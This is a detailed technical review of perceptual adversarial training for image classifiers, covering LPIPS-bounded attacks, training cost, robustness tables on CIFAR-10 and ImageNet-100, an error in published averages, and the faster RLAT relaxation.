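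This unequal treatment may account for part of PAT's robustness. To test the effect without LPIPS, Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained classifiers with PGD and lowered the limit for images whose correct label received a low probability, to as little as 3% of the full limit. Average accuracy against attacks and distortions not used in training rose from 40.8% to 44.5% with an L∞ limit, but only from 47.7% to 48.6% with an L2 limit. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in both cases.

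### A distance that changes as the classifier learns

For externally bounded PAT on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AlexNet on the dataset, then used it to measure how much each attack changed an image. In self-bounded PAT, the classifier being trained measures these changes itself, so each weight update alters both the classifier and the limit on the attacks.

This means a classifier could face weaker attacks by inflating its own distances, without getting better at recognizing altered images. Suppose an altered image is at a distance of 0.45, under a limit of 0.5. After some updates, the classifier's internal activations respond more strongly to the same change, and the distance rises to 0.6. The attacker is no longer allowed to use the image, even though its pixels have not changed.

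The weight update does not directly reward this, because it treats the altered images as fixed. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for a fixed set of allowed changes, the gradient of the highest loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at the image where that loss occurs. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond*, apply the theorem to PAT with an AlexNet distance. They caution that neural networks may not meet all its conditions and that a search finds only an approximate maximum.

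Self-bounded training breaks a further condition, because the permitted set changes with the weights. The exact gradient would need an extra term for the effect of the weights on the distance. Omitting this term is probably better, because including it would push the classifier to assign larger distances to successful attack images. Training could still inflate distances as a side effect, which is a good reason to evaluate the finished classifier with a separate network.

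Self-bounded training starts with random weights, so the distance may mean little at first. Laidlaw and colleagues thought the method workable because, in their Mechanical Turk study, LPIPS tracked people's answers better than L2 did even with an untrained network. They concluded that the training images are aligned with human perception from the first few passes through the data. In Zhang and colleagues' forced-choice test, however, a network with random weights barely beat L2. A poor distance at the start probably does little damage, because the classifier still gets most images wrong and the attacker doesn't alter those.

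The argument also depends on the distance staying useful throughout training. Results for untrained and normally trained networks make this plausible, but they do not cover networks partway through PAT, whose activations have adapted to perceptual attacks.

### An effective limit above the reported one

Laidlaw and colleagues left the final projection out of Fast-LPA to save time, so training images can exceed the distance limit ε. Projecting by bisection would add eleven passes through the distance network for each image that needed it, increasing the self-bounded search's forward passes for that image by more than half.

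When they also trained a self-bounded classifier with the projection, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.4% to 83.9%, but its robustness fell considerably. The results with projection at a limit of 0.5 closely matched those without it at 0.4, so omitting the projection seems to raise the effective limit by about a quarter. If that ratio holds at higher limits, the main self-bounded classifier, which they trained at a stated limit of 0.5, faced attacks comparable to projected ones at about 0.63.

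Two classifiers trained at the same ε may therefore have been trained against attacks of different strength. How far the attacks overshoot ε depends on the number of search steps and on how fast the penalty for exceeding it grows. Repeating PAT with a stricter search at the same ε should give higher clean accuracy and less robustness, so a fair comparison with the original would need a larger ε.

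### Counting the computation

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the search for adversarial examples. A forward pass runs an image through a network to get its output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Laidlaw and colleagues give formulas for the number of passes, which produce the following counts for a ten-step search.

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes | Network |
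|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10 | Classifier |
| Fast-LPA, self-bounded | 21 | 11 | Classifier |
| Fast-LPA, externally bounded | 31 | 21 | Classifier and AlexNet |

The self-bounded search needs two forward passes per step. The first gives the classifier's scores and the activations for the distance, and the second measures the trial move that sets the step length. One more forward pass records the activations of the original image. The eleventh backward pass may be an error, since the printed algorithm computes one gradient per step and, according to the accompanying text, the search needs no more backward passes than PGD.

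Laidlaw and colleagues describe PAT as nearly as fast as adversarial training, but this understates how much slower the self-bounded version is. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the search takes as long as 43 forward passes, 43% more than the 30 for PGD. If the two passes take equally long, the difference is 60%. Exempting misclassified images from the search saves some of this time, but L_p training could use the same rule.

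The externally bounded version has the highest pass count in the table but may take less compute. Only ten forward and ten backward passes go through the classifier, as in PGD. The rest go through AlexNet, which has far fewer layers than ResNet-50. Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimate that a Fast-LPA step with AlexNet takes about 1.2 times as long as a PGD step.

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) notes that reducing the number of steps in Fast-LPA to save time is not straightforward, because the penalty weight has to rise during the search and would need retuning. The paper instead proposes RLAT, a faster relaxation of the LPIPS problem.

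### Training times

Laidlaw and colleagues ran self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 in about 12 hours with one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. ImageNet-100 took about five days on four GPUs, or about 480 GPU-hours. That is about forty times as much GPU time, partly because ImageNet-100 has more than twice as many training images and each has about 49 times as many pixels.

Dolatabadi and colleagues independently timed the AlexNet version. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs took 1,683 minutes, or about 28 hours, on one Nvidia V100 GPU. This is 14 minutes per epoch, compared with about 7 for Laidlaw and colleagues' self-bounded version, although the pass count suggests that the AlexNet version should be faster. The algorithm published by Dolatabadi and colleagues attacks every image in a batch, which may explain part of the gap, and the hardware and code also differed.

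They then halved the training time by using fewer images. Their method selects a coreset, a small weighted subset of the training images whose combined gradient is close to that of the full set. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on all the images for 29 passes and then on a coreset of 40% of them, which the method reselected every ten passes. Each selection requires an attack on the whole training set, but the passes in between take much less computation.

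One of the two selection algorithms cut training time from 1,683 to 767 minutes. Clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.2%, but average accuracy against four held-out attacks fell by only 1.5 points. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, using a coreset of half the images cut training time from 5,613 to 2,817 minutes and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 87.0%.

L∞ training has a shortcut that saves much more time. Fast adversarial training replaces the ten-step PGD search with a single step from a random starting point. In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues with the smaller ResNet-18, it took 0.52 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 2.44 minutes for PGD. The method relies on the simple formula for the best L∞ step, so it does not work for LPIPS.

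Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with training CIFAR-10 classifiers on L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv together, minimizing either the average or the largest of the four losses. Both versions of joint training run every attack on every batch, and they took four times as long as PAT. Choosing one attack at random for each batch avoids this extra computation. It was the only one of the three joint strategies they considered feasible on ImageNet-100, but it gave much less robustness than PAT.

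### The cost in clean accuracy

The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images that Laidlaw and colleagues report for their main classifiers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 89.1% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 86.8% | 81.7% |
| L2 adversarial training | 85.0% | 75.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 75.7% |

On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT raises the error rate on unperturbed images from 5.2% with ordinary training to 17.6%, and the AlexNet version raises it to 28.4%. Much of this increase comes from adversarial training in general, since self-bounded PAT's accuracy is less than three points below that of L2 training on both datasets.

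The poor result for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 reflects a large training limit of 1. Clean accuracy was 80.0% at a limit of 0.7, and Dolatabadi and colleagues reached 86.0% at 0.5 with their own training setup. Clean accuracy under PAT therefore depends mostly on the size of the change the classifier has to withstand, so it is hard to judge the method from an accuracy figure reported without its limit.

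Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge the loss but argue that PAT offers a better trade-off than L_p training. On both datasets, they found at least one PAT classifier with higher clean and robust accuracy than other adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet-100, the AlexNet version had 0.4 points higher clean accuracy than L2 training and about twice its union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a self-bounded classifier trained with a constant penalty weight had 85.1% clean accuracy and 8.1% union accuracy, compared with 85.0% and 4.0% for L2 training.

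The reply does not apply to training on several attacks. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the average loss over four attacks had a clean accuracy of 86.8% and a union accuracy of 14.7%, both higher than that PAT classifier's. But it had the advantage of training on the same kinds of attack used in the test, and it took about four times as long to train.

A larger training limit trades clean accuracy for robustness, so Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that a fair comparison should hold clean accuracy roughly constant. They adjusted the limits of several methods to do this, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PAT averaged 49.4% against seven held-out attacks and distortions, at 80.3% clean accuracy. L∞ training averaged 40.8% at 80.0% clean accuracy, but L2 training came closer to PAT, averaging 47.7% at 78.6% clean accuracy.

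## Accuracy against attacks held out of training, 2020–2021

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is meant to protect a classifier from kinds of attack it was not trained on. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers with PAT and with several other methods, then attacked them with pixel noise, warps and colour changes. PAT had the highest union accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Its accuracy on ImageNet-100 was more than twice that of the next best method. On CIFAR-10, the self-bounded version was only half a percentage point ahead of a classifier trained on the test attacks themselves.

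### The attacks and their limits

The PAT classifiers trained only on Fast-LPA images, so the L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv and JPEG attacks were all held out. Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack in the list. For example, a classifier that withstands each of three attacks on 90% of images and a fourth on none has an average accuracy of 67.5% but a union accuracy of zero.

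On CIFAR-10, StAdv and ReColorAdv used the limits from their original papers. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives these limits as 0.05 and 0.06. On ImageNet-100, all the attacks ran at the medium strengths from the Mechanical Turk study, at which people noticed the changes in between 11% and 42% of the images.

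Laidlaw and colleagues tested L2 and L∞ robustness with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. They tested StAdv (warping) and ReColorAdv (recolouring) less thoroughly, using a single search each, with 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet-100, according to the commands in their code repository, *perceptual advex*. The accuracies under these two attacks are therefore more likely to be too high than those under L2 and L∞, and PAT's lead comes mainly from these two attacks.

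### ImageNet-100

The table gives the percentage of test images that each ResNet-50 classified correctly. The attack limits are 4 for L∞ and 1,200 for L2 (with pixel values from 0 to 255), 0.125 for JPEG, 0.05 for StAdv, 0.06 for ReColorAdv and 0.5 for LPA, which measures distance with AlexNet. The union covers the first five attacks.

| Training | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
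|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| One random attack per batch | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Self-bounded PAT had 2.6 times the union accuracy of L2 training, and the AlexNet version had 2.1 times. This lead came entirely from the warping and recolouring attacks. Under L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, the L2-trained classifier was 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than self-bounded PAT, although it had not trained on L∞ or JPEG attacks either. Under StAdv, the warping attack, its accuracy was less than half of PAT's.

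PAT's errors also overlap more across attacks. The L2-trained classifier was correct on 22.8% of images under StAdv, a warping attack, but on only 12.3% under all five attacks, so it misclassified almost half of the images it got right under StAdv when they were attacked another way. Self-bounded PAT had its lowest single-attack accuracy, 37.7%, under the L2 attack, and it misclassified only about one in seven of the images it got right under L2 when they were attacked another way.

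Specialized training is still better than PAT against a known attack. Classifiers trained only on JPEG, StAdv or ReColorAdv correctly classified 74.8%, 65.3% and 69.3% of images under the attack they were trained on, well above PAT's figures, but each had a union accuracy below 1%.

Laidlaw and colleagues claim in their abstract that their model is more than twice as accurate as the next best model against the union of five attacks. This is true among the methods they compared on ImageNet-100, but they left out the two strongest forms of training on several attacks, which required too much computation. The only multi-attack baseline they ran there, which picks a random attack for each batch, is a poor substitute for those two. On CIFAR-10, where they tried all three, it reached a union accuracy of 0.7%, compared with 14.7% and 21.4% for the others.

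### CIFAR-10 and training on several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the two computationally intensive methods, which minimize either the average or the largest of the losses from several attacks. Each method made classifiers more robust to the combined attacks than training on any single attack did, but less robust than Tramèr and Boneh thought possible. Both classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the classifiers were partly memorizing those images.

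Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that neither maximum-loss nor average-loss training reliably minimizes the worst-case error, even though maximum-loss training, like union accuracy, is based on the worst attack on each image. They also found that both methods can settle on unexpected trade-offs between attacks. They proposed combining the attacks within each step of a single search, so that the search can use the whole permitted region instead of only the part available to one attack. Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT only with the simpler methods.

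In the CIFAR-10 results below, the attack limits are 8/255 for L∞, 1 for L2 (with each pixel value scaled from 0 to 1), 0.05 for StAdv, 0.06 for ReColorAdv and 0.5 for LPA, which measures distance with an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are again percentages for ResNet-50s, and the union covers the first four attacks.

| Training | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
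| L∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, average loss | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four attacks, maximum loss | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularization | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

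PAT far outperforms adversarial training on a single pixel distance. TRADES, a variant of L∞ adversarial training that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and altered images, had the best union accuracy of that approach, at 4.6%. PAT's lead over maximum-loss training is smaller, at only 0.5 points for the self-bounded version and 6.4 points for the AlexNet version. The 0.5-point gap amounts to 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and a second training run could easily reverse it.

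The multi-attack classifier had trained on the test attacks and took four times as long to train, so even equal accuracy would count in PAT's favour. But a defender who can list the likely attacks and run the longer training could use multi-attack training instead, which is about as robust as self-bounded PAT and has slightly higher clean accuracy (84.0% compared with 82.4%).

Under L∞ attacks, the two PAT classifiers correctly classified 30.2% and 28.7% of images, compared with 49.0% after L∞ training. Under L2 attacks, their accuracy was 13 to 15 points lower than with L2 training. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects only small pixel changes.

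### A defence without attacks or a perceptual distance

Manifold regularization comes from Jin and Rinard's *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It adds a training penalty that discourages the classifier's output from changing much near each natural image, whether or not the classifier labels that image correctly. It uses no adversarial examples in training. Jin and Rinard report that it performs about as well as existing defences with roughly a tenth of the computation.

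On CIFAR-10, manifold regularization's union accuracy of 21.2% almost equaled that of self-bounded PAT, but its clean accuracy was much lower (72.1% compared with 82.4%). The AlexNet version of PAT is a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy was 71.6%, and its union accuracy was 6.6 points higher than manifold regularization's. Nearly all of that advantage again came from StAdv. Manifold regularization did better against L∞ and L2 attacks, and its accuracy against LPA was 9.1%, compared with 9.8% for PAT.

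In the last pair of figures, a classifier trained without perceptual attacks or any perceptual distance resisted LPA about as well as the best classifier trained on perceptual attacks, even though LPA searches within an LPIPS limit. Some of PAT's robustness may therefore come from a general insensitivity to small changes, which other methods can also produce.

### An error in the published averages

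Laidlaw and colleagues also report an "unseen mean", the average accuracy over all attacks that a classifier did not train on. They write that PAT nearly doubled robustness by this measure on CIFAR-10, from 26% to 49%, and raised it by around 15 points on ImageNet-100. The accuracies they report for individual attacks show smaller gains.

On CIFAR-10, the L2-trained classifier has accuracies of 39.5% against L∞, 7.8% against StAdv and 53.5% against ReColorAdv, the three attacks not used in its training. The average is 33.6%, but the published figure is 25.3%, close to the 25.2% obtained by dividing the sum by four instead of three. The other classifiers trained on a single attack show the same pattern on both datasets, as if the attack used in training had been counted as zero. PAT's averages are correct because all the attacks they include were unseen.

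The next table repeats the comparison using the same attacks for every classifier, leaving out L2 because one of the classifiers trained on it.

| Average accuracy without the L2 attack | CIFAR-10 (3 attacks) | ImageNet-100 (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 training | 33.6% | 39.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 49.2% | 48.6% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 53.6% | 45.6% |

PAT still has a clear advantage of 16 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 9 points on ImageNet-100, but it does not double the average on either dataset.

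### Low accuracy inside the trained set

The strongest perceptual attack, LPA, still makes PAT classifiers misclassify most images. At a limit of 0.5, the highest accuracy was 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. PAT trains on Fast-LPA, a shortened version of the same attack.

On CIFAR-10, a mismatch between the training and test limits cannot explain the failure. The AlexNet version was trained at a limit of 1 and faced LPA at 0.5, both measured with an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, so the test images were well within the size of change that the classifier was trained to resist. A more likely cause is the difference in search effort, since Fast-LPA takes ten steps and LPA up to 200. The classifier may have learned to resist the changes that a short search finds but not others of the same size.

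The comparison is less clear on ImageNet-100. The training commands in *perceptual advex* set a limit of 0.25 for both versions of PAT. If the published AlexNet-trained classifier used that setting, LPA at 0.5 tested it at twice its training limit. For the self-bounded classifier, which had the 2.4% accuracy, the training and attack limits are roughly equivalent, because AlexNet distances on this dataset are about twice those from ResNet-50.

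Accuracy under LPA is only loosely related to robustness in general. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using LPA to predict it because the classifiers that resisted LPA best also had the best union and average accuracies. On CIFAR-10, however, manifold regularization had 9.1% accuracy under LPA and self-bounded PAT had 2.1%, yet PAT had slightly higher union accuracy. Lowering self-bounded PAT's limit from 0.5 to 0.4 raised its accuracy under LPA to 3.2% but reduced its union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%.

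### Similar distances as an explanation

To explain why PAT resists such different attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues generated images with the five held-out attacks on ImageNet-100 and measured how far each image was from its original. The L2 and L∞ distances varied widely between attacks. An L_p limit large enough to cover all five would also allow very strong noise, and training on that noise would ruin the classifier. LPIPS distances were much more alike for attacks of similar visibility, so a moderate LPIPS limit could cover all five.

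The contrast with pixel distances may be less sharp than these plots suggest. In their conference slides, Laidlaw and colleagues report that visibility in the Mechanical Turk study had a correlation of 0.88 with L2 and 0.94 with LPIPS.

The explanation requires the held-out attacks to lie inside the training limit and the classifier to resist every change within that limit. If both were true, protection against warping and recolouring would follow. The CIFAR-10 results count against both conditions. LPA shows that the classifiers are not robust inside the limit, and the average test attack exceeded it by 76% for self-bounded PAT and 13% for the AlexNet version.

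The 76% probably overstates how far the self-bounded classifier had to generalize. Fast-LPA has no final projection, so the effective limit was probably nearer 0.63, which would put the average test attack about 40% beyond it. These averages also combine four attacks and do not show what share of each attack's images fell inside the limit. Even so, the classifier must be robust to many changes larger than those it trained on.

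From the same measurements, Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the AlexNet version had the higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10 because its test attacks were only slightly larger than its training attacks. To check this, they retrained it at a limit of 0.7, and its union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. They say the average test attack was then about 80% beyond the limit, similar to the self-bounded version, but their average distance of 1.13 is only 61% above 0.7. The retrained AlexNet version did worse than the self-bounded one (16.7% compared with 21.9%) even though its test attacks exceeded the stated limit by less, so the distance beyond the limit matters but does not fully account for the difference between the two.

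### Small changes to the limit

Laidlaw and colleagues trained nine versions of PAT on CIFAR-10, including the two main ones. The variants change the distance limit or parts of the Fast-LPA search, such as the shrinking step size and the rising penalty weight. One adds the projection step that Fast-LPA lacks, and another attacks every training image, including those the classifier already misclassifies. The table lists all nine in order of accuracy under StAdv.

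| Version of PAT | Limit | L∞ | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded, lower limit | 0.4 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Self-bounded, with projection | 0.5 | 35.7 | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| Self-bounded, constant penalty weight | 0.5 | 33.7 | 27.8 | 8.1 |
| AlexNet, lower limit | 0.7 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
| Self-bounded, constant step size | 0.5 | 37.5 | 39.7 | 17.2 |
| Self-bounded, constant step size and weight | 0.5 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 19.6 |
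| Self-bounded, main version | 0.5 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.9 |
| Self-bounded, every image attacked | 0.5 | 29.8 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| AlexNet, main version | 1.0 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

The classifiers rank in the same order by StAdv accuracy as by union accuracy. Their accuracy under L∞ attacks varies only from 28.7% to 37.5%, while their accuracy under StAdv ranges from 10.3% to 64.5%. In these experiments, higher union accuracy therefore mostly reflects more resistance to StAdv's small warps. In the last five rows, however, accuracy is lower under L∞ than under StAdv, and by the last row L∞ accuracy almost alone determines union accuracy. The main AlexNet version withstands L∞ attacks on 28.7% of images and all four attacks on 27.8%, so more resistance to warping would barely raise its union accuracy.

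The result is fragile, since adding the projection lowers union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. The projection keeps every training image within the stated limit, so the search follows the training formula more closely. The drop comes entirely from StAdv, where accuracy falls by 28.5 points. Accuracy under the other three attacks rises, by 5.5 points for L∞, 3.6 for L2 and 2.3 for ReColorAdv.

With a union accuracy of 5.8%, PAT would barely have beaten TRADES, which reached 4.6% and had about one point more clean accuracy. Maximum-loss training, at 21.4%, would have been far ahead of both. PAT's standing in the CIFAR-10 comparison therefore depends on a detail of Fast-LPA that Laidlaw and colleagues chose to save time.

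The projection lowers average accuracy much less than union accuracy. Self-bounded PAT averages 42.3% over L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv with the projection and 49.2% without it, compared with 33.6% for L2 training. With the projection, PAT therefore keeps a moderate advantage on unseen attacks but loses its large advantage in union accuracy.

The size of the limit may also explain why the two versions of PAT rank in opposite order on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version had the looser limit, higher union accuracy and lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the self-bounded version had higher union accuracy and lower clean accuracy. If the commands in *perceptual advex* match the published ImageNet-100 classifiers, it also had the looser limit, because both versions used 0.25 and AlexNet distances are about twice as large.

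### Training on warps and colours at double strength

To the surprise of Laidlaw and colleagues, the AlexNet version of PAT was more accurate under StAdv on CIFAR-10 (64.5%) than a classifier trained on StAdv itself (53.9%). Self-bounded PAT likewise reached 71.0% under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for a classifier trained on that attack.

They suspected that PAT benefits from training on a wider range of changes, so they retrained the two specialized classifiers with the limits doubled. Accuracy at the original test strength rose to 76.1% under StAdv and 81.2% under ReColorAdv, both well above PAT. Training on larger changes than those in the test is therefore enough to beat ordinary specialized training, even without a perceptual distance.

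In the same experiment, raising the attack limit during training was not enough to make a classifier resist all four attacks. Training on larger warps, using double-strength StAdv, gave very little resistance to noise. That classifier withstood L∞ attacks on 0.2% of images and L2 attacks on 0.5%, and it withstood ReColorAdv on 13.9%. The classifier trained on double-strength ReColorAdv withstood StAdv on 0.3%. PAT's resistance to all four attacks must therefore come partly from the variety of changes its search can produce, and not only from their size.

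### The metric or the size of the limit

These results don't establish how much LPIPS itself contributes. A fair test would vary the limit for both PAT and L2 training, then compare classifiers with the same clean accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that L2 training at a wide enough limit would perform poorly, but they report only one L2-trained classifier per dataset. Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared the two methods on a smaller network at roughly equal clean accuracy. Against seven held-out attacks and distortions, PAT's average accuracy was only 1.7 points higher than that of L2 training.

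More recent work weakens the case that LPIPS is responsible for resistance to warping. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wider network than ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks, using no perceptual distance and no warped images. For each image, their training also searches within the L2 limit for the altered copy whose raw classifier scores differ most from those of the original, and adds a penalty on the L2 distance between the two lists of scores.

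The penalty raised the classifier's accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%, slightly above self-bounded PAT's 46.4%. It also raised union accuracy from 1.2% to 31.3% over the same four kinds of attack that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, to 89.4%.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Dai and colleagues tested L2 attacks at a limit of 0.5, half the limit Laidlaw and colleagues used, and ran StAdv for only 20 steps instead of 100. The outcome also depends on the strength of the penalty. In a separate experiment with half the penalty weight, accuracy under StAdv was 17.4%. Still, the penalty had a large effect within their own tests, which shows that L2 training can produce much of the resistance to warping that seemed to set PAT apart. The penalty may also work alongside a perceptual distance. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen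 Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal had already combined PAT with a related penalty and reported the best results on unforeseen attacks at the time.

Training on the largest of the four losses reached a union accuracy of 37.4%, higher than the L2 classifier with the penalty, but took 61 hours instead of 17. Knowing the attacks in advance therefore still helped on CIFAR-10 in 2025, as long as the test included only those attacks. Longer lists of attacks are much harder to withstand. Dai and colleagues tested classifiers trained on a single pixel attack, with various penalties, against 12 kinds of attack. The best union accuracy was 8.4%, below the 10% that random guessing would achieve on unaltered images. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, and all 16 also did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

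## Modified training methods and tests by other groups, 2021–2026

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is slow, its classifiers misclassify most images under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), and its resistance to warping depends heavily on the perceptual distance limit used in training. Later researchers found a much faster approximation and a penalty that made PAT classifiers more resistant to LPA. Others used the similarity metric LPIPS to train classifiers on larger pixel changes. PAT also did comparatively well in a benchmark with more attacks, although its worst results were still close to zero.

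### RLAT: changing the activations directly

Most of PAT's training time goes into searching for altered images within the LPIPS limit. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) introduced relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which avoids this search by changing the classifier's internal activations directly.

Suppose that LPIPS compares the activations of only one layer of the classifier. Let φ(x) be those activations for an image x, and let h be the rest of the network, so that the classifier's output is h(φ(x)). The attacker then has to solve

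$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

RLAT replaces this with

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\;\mathcal L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The second problem has the same limit but drops the requirement that some image produce the new activations. It still allows every change available to the original attacker, so the highest loss cannot be lower.

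For example, a layer might have two filters, the second of which always responds twice as strongly as the first. Every image then produces activations of the form (b, 2b). If the loss is the first activation minus the second and the limit is 0.2, an attacker limited to real images can lower b by at most 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.089, which raises the loss by 0.089. RLAT can raise the first activation by 0.141 and lower the second by the same amount, which raises the loss by 0.283. No image produces these activations, so RLAT trains the classifier against a change that no attacker could cause. In return, the limit becomes an ordinary L2 limit, and the best small step has a simple formula.

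With several layers, RLAT relaxes the problem further. LPIPS adds up the differences from all layers and limits the total, whereas RLAT gives each layer its own limit:

$$\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\cdot\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here d_l is the number of activations in layer l, and d_in is the number of values in the input image. A fourth layer with half as many activations as the input has values would get one-eighth of ε. Kireev and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better than the other simple rules they tried, not because it matched human judgements. Changes in earlier layers also shift the activations in later ones, so the total shift in a layer can exceed that layer's limit. RLAT is therefore only loosely connected to the LPIPS distance that people's choices helped to validate.

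One training step runs as follows:

1. Pass the image through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss at six places: the input, the first convolutional layer and the outputs of four later groups of layers.
2. Scale each gradient to the length of that place's limit.
3. Run the classifier again with all six changes added, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

RLAT takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, whereas Fast-LPA needs ten search steps for each image. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and one Nvidia V100 GPU, ordinary training took 0.8 hours, single-step L2 or L∞ training 1.3 hours, RLAT 1.8 hours and PAT 9.4 hours, about five times as long as RLAT. On ImageNet-100, RLAT took 6.2 hours. The only time available for PAT, 120 hours, is not directly comparable because it comes from a larger network on four GPUs of a different type.

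Kireev and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers within a range of LPIPS limits, and RLAT kept higher accuracy than both L2 training and PAT. This comparison provides little evidence about PAT at full strength, because they had picked each method's training limit for its accuracy on naturally damaged images. The PAT limits they tried ran from 0.005 to 0.08, while Laidlaw and colleagues used 0.5 and 1 for their main classifiers. Kireev and colleagues also attacked with Fast-LPA, a less reliable test than LPA. Still, the result shows that a single-step method can produce some resistance to an iterative perceptual attack. This was in doubt because single-step training sometimes teaches a classifier to resist only single-step attacks.

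### Accuracy on damaged images

RLAT was mainly intended to improve accuracy under common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, which are not designed to mislead a classifier. The standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 types of corruption at five severity levels.

Laidlaw and colleagues reported relative errors of 0.49 to 0.50 for PAT on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.54 for L2 training (lower is better). The usual relative measure divides the accuracy that a classifier loses under corruption by the accuracy that a reference classifier loses. Kireev and colleagues point out that this measure ignores absolute accuracy, so a classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score of 0.

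This matters for PAT because its clean accuracy was lower. Suppose the reference classifier loses 20 percentage points. An L2-trained classifier with a relative error of 0.54 would lose 10.8 points, falling from 85.0% to 74.2%. A self-bounded PAT classifier with a relative error of 0.49 would lose 9.8 points, falling from 82.4% to 72.6%. The PAT classifier would still be less accurate, despite its smaller loss.

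Kireev and colleagues compared accuracy directly. The table gives percentages, averaged over all corruptions and severities. The AugMix method trains on random mixtures of edited copies of each image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| PAT | 93.4 | 80.6 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
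| L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

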